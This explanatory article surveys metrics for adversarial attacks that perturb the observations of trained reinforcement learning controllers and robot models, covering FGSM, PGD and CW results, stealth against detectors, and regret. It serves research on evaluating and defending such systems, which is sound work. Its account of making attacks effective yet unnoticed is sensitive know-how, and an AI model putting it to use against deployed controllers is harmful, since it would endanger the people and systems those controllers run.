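# Measuring adversarial attacks on learned control policies: success rate, regret, distribution shift and budget

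## Learned controllers and attacks on what they observe

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and scoring each one. Over many repetitions, the controller comes to favour the actions that score well. In deep reinforcement learning, the controller is a neural network. Researchers have applied such controllers to driving, robotics, electricity grids and video games.

A small, well-chosen change to a neural network's input can produce a very different output, and controllers built from neural networks share this weakness. An attacker who can alter the readings a controller receives, either at the sensor or on the line that carries the data, can cause a bad action without touching anything else.

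Researchers measure the severity of an attack on a controller's observations in several ways, and the same attack can appear severe by one measure and mild by another. They measure how often the controller's action changes (the success rate) and how far it moves on average (the mean absolute error). Adversarial regret is the controller's performance without an attack minus its performance under attack. Researchers also check whether random noise would do as much damage, how far the altered readings depart statistically from ordinary ones, and how much the attacker had to change (the attack's budget).

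### One turn of the control loop

Picture a battery in an office building with solar panels on the roof. Every hour a controller sets it to charge, discharge or stand idle, and the aim is a low electricity bill. One hour goes like this:

1. The environment is in a *state*, $s_t$: the true charge of the battery, the true price of power, the building's demand, the sunshine.
2. Sensors and data feeds deliver an *observation*, $o_t$, which is the set of readings that the controller receives at that time step.
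3. The *policy*, $\pi$, turns the observation into an *action*, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. The policy is the trained function itself, so "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing here.
4. The environment responds with a *reward*, $r_{t+1}$, in this case the hour's electricity cost with a minus sign in front.
5. The environment moves to the next state, $s_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state and on the action. The loop starts again.

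*A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) notes that an observation may differ from the actual state because a sensor can be imprecise. An attacker widens that gap on purpose by adding a *perturbation*, $\delta_t$, to the observation $o_t$. The policy then receives $o_t + \delta_t$ and outputs $\pi(o_t + \delta_t)$. The perturbation itself does not change the battery's true charge, the price or the policy's parameters. Attackers can also tamper with rewards, training data or the machinery that carries out the action, but the measures discussed here concern false readings fed to a policy that has finished training.

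A deep Q-network (DQN), a common type of controller, estimates the total future reward that would follow each available action and outputs the action with the highest estimate. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, describe how a shift in the readings also shifts these estimates, which changes the output if a different action now has the highest one. When two actions are nearly tied, a very small perturbation is enough to change the output.

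### Actions, policies and episodes

The battery with three settings has *discrete* actions, while a controller that sets the charging power to any value between two limits has *continuous* ones. When actions are discrete, one can count an attack as successful if the action changed. A continuous action almost always moves a little when the readings move, so counting changes requires a threshold, and it is more natural to report the size of the movement.

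A *deterministic* policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a *stochastic* policy gives each action a probability and then draws one. Behzadan and Munir note that many trained controllers still choose actions with some randomness, which makes it harder to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour. Two draws from the same clean observation can also differ, so an experimenter who simply counts changed actions could wrongly attribute some of them to the attack. One remedy is to compare the action probabilities, or the most probable action, with and without the attack.

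An *episode* is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as one attempted landing in a simulator or one day of running the battery. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Often the later rewards count for less, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the plain sum. A *clean run* is an episode without perturbations and an *attacked run* is an episode with them. Results vary by chance between episodes, so a fair comparison needs many runs of each kind. For *RoAd-RL*, a software library and benchmark for such tests, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) ran 40 episodes with each of three random seeds at every perturbation size.

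### Kinds of attack, and what epsilon limits

An *untargeted* attack succeeds if it changes the controller's action at all, whereas a *targeted* attack succeeds only if the controller takes the action the attacker chose, such as "discharge now". Targeted attacks are harder, so a success rate of 40 per cent can be weak for an untargeted attack but strong for a targeted one.

The attacker's access to the policy matters as much as the attacker's aim. In a *white-box* attack the attacker has the policy's parameters and can calculate which change to the readings will have the most effect. In a *black-box* attack the attacker lacks the parameters, and often trains a substitute controller on the same task, designs perturbations against it and uses them on the real one. In an early experiment with DQN controllers, Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70 per cent of the perturbations designed against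 one controller also worked on the other. White-box results describe a very well-informed attacker, but keeping the parameters secret gives less protection than one might hope.

Two white-box methods appear in nearly every results table. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts all the readings at once, in a single step, in the most harmful direction according to the network's gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.

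Both need a limit, since an attacker free to write any reading at all could make most controllers do most things. The usual limit is *epsilon* ($\varepsilon$), the largest perturbation that the rules of the experiment permit. In most studies it applies to each reading separately. The mathematical name for this is a bound on the L-infinity norm, which is just the largest absolute change among the features:

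$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

If every reading is scaled from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.05 lets the attacker change all of them at once, each by up to five per cent of its range. Without scaling, the same epsilon could be trivial for one sensor and enormous for another.

Some studies instead bound the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The two limits are easy to confuse because epsilon denotes both. Mohan and colleagues used L-infinity for controllers with discrete actions and L2 for those with continuous actions, and tested both at the same values, up to 0.05. In their driving simulator, which has 25 readings, an attacker can change every reading by 0.05 under L-infinity, but by only 0.01 under L2 if the change is spread evenly, because $0.05/\sqrt{25} = 0.01$. The attacks did not reduce the return of their continuous driving controller, which may be partly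 because its limit was much tighter than an L-infinity limit with the same epsilon.

### Why a classifier's measures do not carry over

FGSM and PGD come from research on image classifiers, as does the practice of reporting a success rate. Each image has a correct label, each wrong label counts as one error, and that error doesn't affect the next image, so the share of wrong labels roughly measures the damage.

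A controller's errors do not add up in this way, because the same perturbation and the same changed action can have different consequences at different times. Suppose the policy charges the battery whenever the price reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.30. The true price is 0.28, but the attacker adds 0.05, so the policy receives 0.33 and leaves the battery idle. That counts as one changed action. If the next hour is just as cheap, the battery charges then and the bill hardly changes. If this was the last cheap hour before an expensive evening, the building has to buy power at the peak.

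The delay makes the damage hard to attribute. In Behzadan and Munir's example, a chess player may receive no reward until the game is over. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, that an attack's effects may also take several steps to appear, which makes it harder to judge how well the attack worked.

Lin and colleagues, whose work Behzadan and Munir review, attacked game-playing controllers only at moments when the best and worst actions differed greatly in value. They perturbed a quarter of the observations and did as much damage as attacks on every observation. Wu and colleagues report a result by Hussenot and colleagues, who used false observations to steer a DQN controller in the game *Space Invaders* towards the actions of a chosen policy. This counts as a success for a targeted attack, but the controller's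 score rose substantially, so the attack improved its return.

Returns can also mislead. Mohan and colleagues average the return over their range of epsilons and divide by the clean return, so that 1.0 means no loss. One undefended controller in a lunar-landing simulator scored between 1.28 and 1.47, apparently performing better under attack than without it. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the controller was poor to begin with and small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. Another controller, in the driving simulator, scored exactly 1.000 under all three attacks, with and without each of six defences, even though some of those defences distorted the readings enough to ruin other controllers. A plausible explanation is that this policy does nearly the same thing whatever it observes, which would leave an attacker nothing to exploit but would also mean the policy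 has little skill. Counting how many actions change under attack would settle whether this is the case, which the return cannot do.

### Doing harm and going unnoticed

All these numbers relate to two separate questions, whether the attack did harm and whether anyone would have noticed it. Wu and colleagues require the attacker's perturbations to be effective, meaning that they keep lowering the long-term return, and stealthy, meaning that they avoid conspicuous anomalies in the environment or the controller's behaviour.

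Success rate, mean absolute error and regret all relate to harm, some more directly than others. An attack must change an action before it can do harm, while a fall in return is itself harm, at least so far as the reward captures what the owner cares about. The statistical distance between clean and perturbed readings and the detector's alarm rate both indicate how noticeable the attack is. Epsilon relates to both harm and detection, since a larger one gives the attacker more power and usually makes the attack easier to detect.

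Even small changes to the data can be detected. The assumption that they go unnoticed comes from work on images, where the test was whether a person could see the difference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, argue that power systems need a different standard, because an attack there has to get past both the system operator and any detectors the utility has installed. The altered readings also have to be consistent with physical laws. A battery that reports a falling charge while it is charging looks wrong however small the discrepancy, while a larger error that fits the physics may look normal.

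Harm can also give an attack away. An operator who never inspects a single reading may still see the electricity bill double.

### What surveys found in practice

Researchers surveying the field have criticized its measures for years. In 2018 Behzadan and Munir called the metrics in use "generally ad hoc and non-generalizable". Some papers reported the smallest epsilon at which an attack succeeded, others the number of steps or episodes an attacker needed, and others the percentage of perturbations that transferred between models. The only measure they shared was mean return, which made it difficult to compare two papers on the same problem.

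Two years later Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that accuracy alone is not enough for a system that acts over time. They listed three measures from work by Kiourti and colleagues:

- the performance gap, which is the difference in performance between the normal controller and the attacked one;
- the percentage of target actions, which is how often the attacked controller did what the attacker wanted;
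- the time to failure, which is the number of consecutive states an attacker must perturb before the controller fails completely.

The performance gap is the same measure as adversarial regret, and the percentage of target actions is the success rate of a targeted attack. Of the three measures, only time to failure records how long the attacker must keep going. All three measure harm, but not whether anyone would have noticed the attack. Ilahi and colleagues judged the existing measures insufficient and asked for standard benchmarks.

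Evaluation has improved less than one would expect. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that there was still no unified standard for evaluating these systems under attack. They found that most studies use their own tasks and particular attack scenarios, and focus on performance while paying too little attention to safety constraints, compute use and real-time requirements. In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues called the field "highly fragmented" because studies differed in attack settings, budgets, metrics and reporting. They had a reason to stress the problem, since they were introducing a library meant to fix it, but Wu and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion in their survey the year before.

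The benchmark by Mohan and colleagues is a step towards comparable results. It runs 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence through 115,200 episodes under one procedure, and the library can report average return, the worst outcomes, safety violations and sensitivity to epsilon. These all measure harm, and the benchmark scores even its detector, a defence that replaces suspicious readings with earlier ones, by return. For the DQN controller in the lunar-landing task under FGSM, switching on the detector lowered the normalised score from 0.793 to −2.018. A drop this large may mean that the detector flags many harmless readings, but the results table omits the false-alarm rate (the share of clean readings flagged), which would show whether it does.

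## Evidence from single decisions: success rate and mean absolute error

An experimenter can test an attack at any time step, without waiting for the episode to end, by giving the policy the clean observation and then the perturbed one and comparing the two actions. The success rate and the mean absolute error both come from this comparison. Neither uses the reward, so they show whether the attack changed the action but not how much reward the policy lost as a result.

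### Counting changed actions

Let $A$ be the set of time steps that the attacker perturbs and $|A|$ the number of them. For an untargeted attack, the attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(o_t+\delta_t) \neq \pi(o_t)\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For a targeted attack, in which the attacker wants the action $a^*_t$, it is

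$$\text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[\pi(o_t+\delta_t) = a^*_t\right]$$

The untargeted formula compares two actions at the same step of the same attacked run. Comparing step 50 of an attacked run with step 50 of a clean run would be a mistake, because the first changed action puts the two runs in different states, and the policy would then act differently even if the attacker stopped.

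The choice of denominator can change the success rate a great deal. Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps, and the attacker perturbs 50 of them and changes the action on 40. The success rate is 80 per cent of the attacked steps but 20 per cent of all steps. An attacker who perturbs only steps where two actions are nearly tied can reach a very high rate on a few steps, so a rate per attacked step means little without the share of steps attacked.

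In *MI-RFGSM*, Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick avoid the problem by attacking every step and counting one attempt per step, which makes the two denominators equal. In *ACADIA*, a reworked version of the study published at a 2022 IEEE conference, Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues explain that a fixed attack rate keeps the comparison between attacks fair, but concede that attacking every step would be easier to detect.

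"Success rate" has other meanings in related work. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) perturbs a controller's actions instead of its observations and counts how many times per episode the attack steers it to a chosen place. The paper's "success rate" of 11.12 for a simulated point robot is a number of arrivals in 1,000 steps. In robotics, the term usually refers to the robot's success at its own task, so a low rate means a strong attack. *BadWAM* (2026), which studies attacks on robot models that predict the future alongside their actions, uses the term this way.

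### Success rate and score in Pong

Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick compared MI-RFGSM, their multi-step variant of FGSM, with several established attacks. One test used the video game Pong, where the final score runs from −21 (every point lost) to +21 (every point won). The table gives the results of untargeted attacks on a DQN controller trained with RADIAL, a defence that limits how far small perturbations can shift the network's outputs.

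| Attack | Success rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| CW (1,000 iterations) | 3% | +20.85 |
| FGSM | 28% | +20.75 |
| DI-FGSM | 73% | −19.87 |
| MI-FGSM | 75% | −20.56 |
| MI-RFGSM | 98% | −20.91 |
| PGD | 99% | −20.96 |

CW is the Carlini–Wagner method, a slow attack that searches for a small perturbation. DI-FGSM and MI-FGSM are iterated versions of FGSM. CW uses an L2 norm, while the other attacks use an L-infinity limit of 8/255, so the CW row isn't directly comparable with the rest.

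With the defence, FGSM changed 28 per cent of the controller's actions, yet the controller still won almost every point. At 73 per cent it lost almost every point, and at 99 per cent its score was only about one point lower. Without the defence, FGSM changed 85 per cent of the actions and the other attacks changed all of them, but the controller scored −21 every time. In this game, the success rate is informative mainly somewhere between 28 and 73 per cent, a range in which the untargeted tests have no data point.

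Part of the reason may be that the success rate counts changes of action that don't change the paddle's movement. Pong has six actions in the usual simulator, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still. A switch from "right" to "right and fire" counts as a success under the formula, although both actions move the paddle in the same way. Grouping the actions by their effect before counting would remove such cases. It would not remove changes that do little harm because of when they happen, since that depends on the task's dynamics.

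Targeted attacks can also hit their targets by luck. Ali and colleagues drew the target actions at random in both versions of the study. With six actions, a policy that does not react to the attack will still take the target action one time in six, or 16.7 per cent. In *ACADIA*, CW hit its target in 16 or 17 per cent of attempts on the defended Pong controller, however many iterations it ran, and FGSM did so in 16 per cent. BankHeist has 18 actions, so the chance rate is 5.6 per cent, and CW hit its target in 4 to 6 per cent of attempts on the defended controller. None of these attacks seems to have steered the controller towards the target. The earlier version reports 0 per cent for CW in the same Pong test, so the two versions presumably treated accidental matches differently.

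A success rate can also reveal an error elsewhere in a results table. The earlier version gives the defended BankHeist controller a mean score of 0 and a success rate of 0 per cent under CW with 1,000 iterations. A success rate of 0 per cent means the attack changed no actions, so it could not have reduced a competent controller's score to 0. The conference version gives a score of 252 and a success rate of 3 per cent for the same test, which is far more believable.

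### Policies that choose at random

Two draws from a stochastic policy can differ even when nobody is attacking. If the policy gives its actions the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two independent draws disagree with probability

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

If a policy charges a battery with probability 0.7 and leaves it idle with probability 0.3, two independently sampled actions differ with probability $1 - 0.49 - 0.09 = 0.42$. An "attack" that adds nothing to the readings would therefore have a success rate of 42 per cent.

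Subtracting the 42 per cent does not solve the problem. If an attack reverses the odds to 30/70, the draws disagree 58 per cent of the time, only 16 points above the baseline, although the policy's preference has flipped. If an attack makes the policy charge every time, the draws disagree 30 per cent of the time, which is 12 points below the baseline even though the attack has changed the policy's behaviour.

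Comparing the most probable action before and after the attack gives a clearer result in these two cases (changed in the first, unchanged in the second), but it ignores any shift in probabilities that leaves the most probable action the same. A shift from 70/30 to 51/49 counts as no change, while a slightly larger shift to 49/51 counts as a full success.

The alternative is to compare the two sets of probabilities themselves. *Total variation distance* is the simplest such measure:

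$$D_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_a - q_a|$$

Here $p$ is the clean distribution over actions and $q$ is the attacked one. The distance is 0 without an attack, 0.4 when the odds go from 70/30 to 30/70, and 0.3 when the attacked policy always charges. It equals the smallest possible share of decisions on which two policies with those odds disagree, so it is a natural replacement for the success rate. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) names it as an objective for more efficient attacks in continuous control.

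Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, chose the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}\;da$$

For discrete actions, a sum replaces the integral. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and grows without limit as their overlap shrinks. They argue that an attack on one sampled action finds only a local weakness. In continuous control, the policy can often choose a neighbouring action that works almost as well, so the attacker has to move the whole distribution.

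They tested this on three simulated car-navigation tasks, averaging the reward over 1,000 episodes in each of three independent experiments. In the task where the car has to reach buttons, the reward was 9.15 without an attack, 6.97 under PGD with 100 iterations and 5.38 under their attack. Averaged across the tasks, they report a reward reduction 18.67 per cent larger than the best rival's. Most of that average comes from the button task, where the advantage was about 45 per cent, compared with between 5 and 7 per cent in the other two. In the button task, they also tried replacing the Bhattacharyya distance with the Kullback–Leibler, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances, but all three led to higher rewards.

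These results support using the Bhattacharyya distance as an attacker's objective. It is less clear that the distance is a good measure of attacks, because Duan and colleagues judged every attack by reward and did not report the distances reached. In the battery example, the distance is 0.09 when the odds reverse and 0.18 when the policy always charges, so it ranks the two changes in the opposite order from total variation.

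The Bhattacharyya distance $D_B$ also depends on how random the policy was before the attack. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart, $D_B = d^2/(8\sigma^2)$. A steering shift of 0.1 gives a distance of 0.005 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 0.05. The average steering command moves equally far in both cases, but the distance is a hundred times larger for the less random policy. $D_B$ therefore measures how easily the two policies can be told apart by their choices, and the actions themselves must be measured to find how far the commands moved.

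### When every action moves a little

A controller with continuous actions might set the charging power to 0.612 of the maximum on the clean observation and to 0.613 on the perturbed one. This counts as a success under the untargeted formula, so nearly every attack, including random noise, would score close to 100 per cent. A targeted attack would score close to zero, because the controller will almost never output exactly a target such as 0.700.

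Finely graded discrete actions pose nearly the same difficulty. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, changed about 99 per cent of the decisions of a battery controller with 20 power levels, but this had little effect on the building's performance because many of the new levels were close to the old ones. For continuous actions they switched to mean absolute error, the average distance between the original and attacked actions, measured in the units of the action.

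Over $N$ attacked decisions, the *action MAE* of an untargeted attack is

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} |\pi(o_t) - \pi(o_t + \delta_t)|$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen action takes the place of the clean one:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} |a^*_t - \pi(o_t + \delta_t)|$$

An untargeted attacker therefore wants a large MAE, which shows that the controller moved far from the action it would otherwise have chosen, while a targeted attacker wants a small one, which shows that the controller landed near the target. On a scale from −1 to 1, an MAE of 0.05 is excellent for a targeted attack but weak for an untargeted one, so readers cannot interpret a table that does not state the attack's aim.

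The error should be computed on the actions the machine carries out. If a motor accepts values up to 1 and an attack lowers the network's output from 1.4 to 1.1, the raw difference is 0.3 but the motor does the same thing. Lee and colleagues found that controllers whose outputs were often at the limits of the action range were harder to steer off course.

As with any average, very different attacks can share an MAE. A shift of 0.1 at every step and a shift of 1.0 at every tenth step both come to 0.1, though one may be a slight wobble and the other a series of violent jerks. Ali, Yurkovich and Bitrick propose a measure that tells them apart, the *binned success rate* (BSR). It applies a threshold $B$ to each decision. An untargeted attack succeeds if the action moves by more than $B$, and a targeted one if the action lands within $B$ of the target:

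$$\text{BSR}_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[|\pi(o_t) - \pi(o_t+\delta_t)| > B\right]$$

$$\text{BSR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[|a^*_t - \pi(o_t+\delta_t)| < B\right]$$

With $B = 0.5$, the success rate is 0 per cent for the constant wobble and 10 per cent for the occasional jerks. The rate depends on the threshold, and the study recommends using at least two thresholds. *ACADIA* uses a single threshold of 0.1 and calls the measure ASR-C. The conference paper justifies this value by arguing that such a shift is a large enough departure from the best action, but how large is enough must depend on the machine.

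They also define *attack sensitivity* as the MAE on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{AS} = -\log_{10}(\text{MAE})$$

An MAE of 0.1 gives a sensitivity of 1, an MAE of 0.001 gives 3, and an MAE above 1 gives a negative number. The scale is useful for targeted attacks that land very close to their targets, because a table rounded to two decimals would show MAEs of 0.004 and 0.001 both as 0.00.

### Results with a walking robot

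The main continuous test in *MI-RFGSM* used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose joint motors take values between −1 and 1, so that a motor's setting can change by at most 2. The controller was a DDPG agent, a common type for continuous actions. These are the untargeted results without a defence:

| Attack | Action MAE | Moved by more than 0.1 | Moved by more than 1.0 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
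| CW (1,000 iterations) | 1.47 | 99.3% | 87.6% | −112 |
| I-RFGSM | 1.19 | 96.8% | 66.6% | −45 |
| MI-RFGSM | 1.16 | 96.9% | 63.7% | −199 |
| PGD | 1.15 | 97.1% | 63.8% | −799 |
| CW (20 iterations) | 0.93 | 93.7% | 45.9% | −1,430 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.23 | 61.8% | 2.0% | 458 |
| FGSM | 0.22 | 60.3% | 1.6% | 455 |

MAE and return both separate the two weak attacks from the five strong ones, but they rank the strong attacks differently. The attack with the largest MAE left the robot with a return of −112, while CW with 20 iterations changed the actions much less and lowered the return to −1,430. PGD and MI-RFGSM had nearly the same MAE, but their returns differed by 600. Some of this is noise, since the standard deviation was 1,000 for CW with 20 iterations and 817 for PGD. Another possible reason is that the simulator normally ends an episode when the robot's body leaves a permitted range of heights.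 A robot that collapses at once has little time to lose reward, while one that keeps thrashing can lose it for hundreds of steps.

The contrast is sharper with a controller defended by state-adversarial (SA) training. CW with 1,000 iterations moved its actions by 0.94 on average, compared with 1.47 for the undefended controller, but the return fell to −1,961. The defence reduced the MAE by about a third, yet the defended robot's return under this attack was far lower than the undefended robot's.

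The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against an Ant controller of another type (PPO), also with SA training, PGD moved the actions by more than 0.2 in 99 per cent of decisions, but by more than 0.3 in none. CW with 1,000 iterations exceeded the lower threshold in 88 per cent of decisions and the higher one in 77 per cent. Reporting only the lower threshold would make PGD look like the stronger attack, even though the mean return was lower under CW (527) than under PGD (887).

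A threshold of 1.0 made almost all targeted attacks on the undefended DDPG controller look successful, with every attack method landing within that distance of the target at least 84 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.1, success rates ranged from 13 per cent for CW with 20 iterations to 69 per cent for MI-RFGSM. Although CW with 20 iterations was the least accurate, it also produced the lowest return of the group, −418. The targets were random, so missing one can be as harmful as hitting it.

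CW with 1,000 iterations had the smallest targeted MAE, 0.083 against 0.087 for MI-RFGSM, but MI-RFGSM had the higher sensitivity, 1.12 against 1.11. The study treats the two measures as interchangeable, which is correct for a single error value. The rankings probably differ because of averaging. Two episodes with errors of 0.01 and 0.19 have the same mean error as two episodes at 0.10 each, but their mean sensitivity is 1.36 instead of 1. Averaging the logarithms favours an attack with a few extremely precise episodes. The gap here is too small to matter, but tables should state whether the errors were averaged before or after taking the logarithm.

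In *ACADIA*, Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with a controller that had trained against a learned attacker. Their best attack moved the action by more than 0.1 in every decision and cut the return from about 4,000 to 321. CW with 20 iterations moved it that far in only 82 per cent of decisions but cut the return to −7. They conclude that their attacks pushed the controller away from its best action without finding the worst one. As in the Ant results, a higher success rate adds little information about damage once an attack moves most actions.

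### Joints with different units

A robot arm's action can combine translations in metres, rotations in radians and a gripper command that is either open or closed. A plain average of the errors across these dimensions is meaningless, since changing from metres to centimetres would multiply the translation errors by a hundred. The usual remedy is to divide each dimension's error by a scale for that dimension, such as its full range, before averaging.

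Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, use a variant of this. They attacked OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, by placing a small coloured patch in the camera's view. Their *normalized action discrepancy* (NAD) divides the deviation in each dimension by the largest deviation possible from the correct action, then averages over the dimensions:

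$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{d^{\,i}_{\text{applied}}}{d^{\,i}_{\text{max}}}$$

An NAD of 100 per cent means that every joint went as far wrong as it could. The score depends on the correct action as well as the size of the deviation from it. On a scale from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.1 is 10 per cent of the possible deviation if the correct action is 0, but about 5 per cent if it is 0.9. Wang and colleagues measure deviation from the correct action in the data, whereas an action MAE measures it from the policy's own clean action. An unattacked model with ordinary errors would therefore also have an NAD above zero. They give no NAD for the clean model, so it is hard to tell how much of each score the patch caused.

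The model divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and picks one, much as a classifier picks a label. A success rate would count a change to the neighbouring step, a difference of about 0.007, as a successful attack, although Wang and colleagues note that such a change hardly affects the robot.

The size of the deviation still predicted failure poorly. In simulation, the model failed at 23.5 per cent of its tasks without an attack. An attack taken from image classification, which only moves the model's output away from the correct label, gave an NAD of 11.4 per cent and a failure rate of 99.5 per cent. An attack designed around the geometry of the arm gave a larger NAD of 14.5 per cent but a lower failure rate of 89.7 per cent. With patches made from real-world footage, two attacks had similar NADs of 26.9 and 27.7 per cent, but failure rates of 70.7 and 100 per cent.

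Part of the explanation is which joint moves. In targeted attacks on a single dimension, forcing any of the three position commands to zero made the robot fail more than 99 per cent of the time. Forcing the command for rotation about one axis to zero caused failure in 67.6 per cent of cases, and Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks don't need that rotation. An average that treats all the joints alike doesn't reflect this difference. One could weight the joints by importance, as *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) does in the objective for an attack on similar robot models, but the weights are a judgement that readers need to know about.

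*BadWAM* reports the mean L2 distance between clean and attacked "chunks", short sequences of actions that the robot model outputs together. L2 distance squares the deviations, so large ones count for more than they do in mean absolute error. The mean absolute error is 0.1 whether an attack shifts only one of four joints by 0.4 or all four by 0.1, but the L2 distance is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Both measures are valid, but results reported in one can't be compared with results reported in the other. L2 distance also grows with the number of joints and the length of the chunk.

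### Reversed actions

MAE does not show whether an attack reverses an action. Suppose a battery controller's action runs from −1 (discharge at full power) to 1 (charge at full power). An attack that moves the action from 0.6 to 0.1 slows charging, while one that moves it from 0.2 to −0.3 discharges the battery during an hour when it should be charging. The absolute error is 0.5 in both cases, but after the second attack the building may have to buy the energy back at a higher price.

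Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore report the share of time steps in which the attack turned charging into discharging or vice versa. On a controller with continuous actions, an ordinary PGD attack reversed 27 per cent of decisions. A version designed to cause reversals, with the same epsilon, reversed 95.7 per cent and raised electricity consumption much more.

The measure suits actions for which zero separates two opposite effects, such as charging and discharging, or steering left and right. A change from 0.01 to −0.01 also counts as a reversal but has no practical effect, so it is sensible to ignore reversals smaller than some threshold.

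For an arm that moves in three dimensions, the counterpart of the sign is the angle between the clean movement and the attacked one. Its cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Wang and colleagues used this cosine and the size of the deviation in their geometric attack, because they reasoned that a steady push in the wrong direction accumulates over many steps. That attack had a failure rate of 89.7 per cent, compared with 99.5 per cent for the attack borrowed from image classification. A wrong direction is bad for a battery that can only charge or discharge, but a large enough error in almost any direction will make a robot arm miss the object it is reaching for.

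## Evidence from whole episodes: adversarial regret, task failure and safety cost

To measure the harm the changed actions cause, an experimenter has to decide what counts as harm and complete runs with and without the attack. Experimenters usually measure lost reward, but measuring task failures or broken safety rules can lead to a very different assessment of the same attack.

### Adversarial regret

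Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, define adversarial regret at time $T$ as

$$\hat{R}_{adv}(T) = R_{nominal}(T) - R_{perturbed}(T)$$

where the two terms are the returns collected up to time $T$ in the clean and the attacked run. $T$ can be the end of the episode or any earlier point of interest.

The choice of $T$ matters whenever costs come before benefits. If a false price stops the battery from charging in the last cheap hour, the building saves, say, €2, so the regret after that hour is −€2. In the evening the building pays €6 for power the battery would have supplied, and by midnight the regret is €4. An experimenter who stopped measuring in the afternoon would conclude that the attack had saved money.

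"Regret" has an older meaning in online learning, where it compares a learner's total reward with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Adversarial regret compares the same trained policy's reward with and without the attack, so a useless policy that ignores its readings has a regret of zero.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use regret to train controllers. For a policy $\pi$, an attacker's rule $\mu$ for altering readings and an observation $z$, they define

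$$\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z) = V^{\pi}(z) - V^{\pi,\mu}(z)$$

where $V$ is the expected return from that point on. The *minimax regret* policy is the one whose largest possible regret, over all attackers, is smallest:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\max_{\mu}\,\delta^{\pi,\mu}(z_0)$$

The two terms in their regret also start from different true states if the attacker alters the first reading. $V^{\pi}(z)$ starts from the observation as if it were the true state, whereas $V^{\pi,\mu}(z)$ starts from the true state behind the altered observation. An experimenter measuring regret in Behzadan and Hsu's sense can instead start both runs from the same true state.

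Searching over all attackers is infeasible, so Belaire and colleagues train on an approximation. At each step, they take the reward the action would earn if the reading were true and subtract the lowest reward it could earn in any true state within epsilon of the reading. They then add up these differences over time. Minimizing the total favours actions that remain acceptable if the readings are slightly wrong, such as leaving more room around another car.

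Belaire and colleagues report both success rates and scores for a highway-driving example in which all the controllers scored about 22 without an attack. A controller trained with RADIAL scored 4.16 under attacks that changed its action in 5 per cent of attempts, while one of the team's own controllers scored 20.1 under attacks that did so in 60 per cent. The RADIAL controller therefore had the higher regret, about 18 compared with 2, despite the lower attack success rate. Its figures are hard to reconcile, however. The table lists six attempts, and if that means six per episode, at most 30 per cent of episodes can have contained a changed action, which seems too few to bring the average down from 22 to 4.

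### Raw, relative and scaled regret

Suppose the return for each of two battery controllers is the money it saves in a day compared with having no battery. The best possible saving is €60 and the worst is −€20, a range of €80.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in clean run | €50 | €20 |
| Saving in attacked run | €30 | €8 |
| Raw regret | €20 | €12 |
| Regret divided by clean return | 40% | 60% |
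| Regret divided by score range | 25% | 15% |
| Extra peak hours with an empty battery | 1 | 2 |

Controller A looks weaker by raw regret and by regret divided by the range. Controller B looks weaker by relative regret and by time spent in an undesired state, which here means an empty battery at peak prices. The owner should still choose A because it saves more than B with or without the attack.

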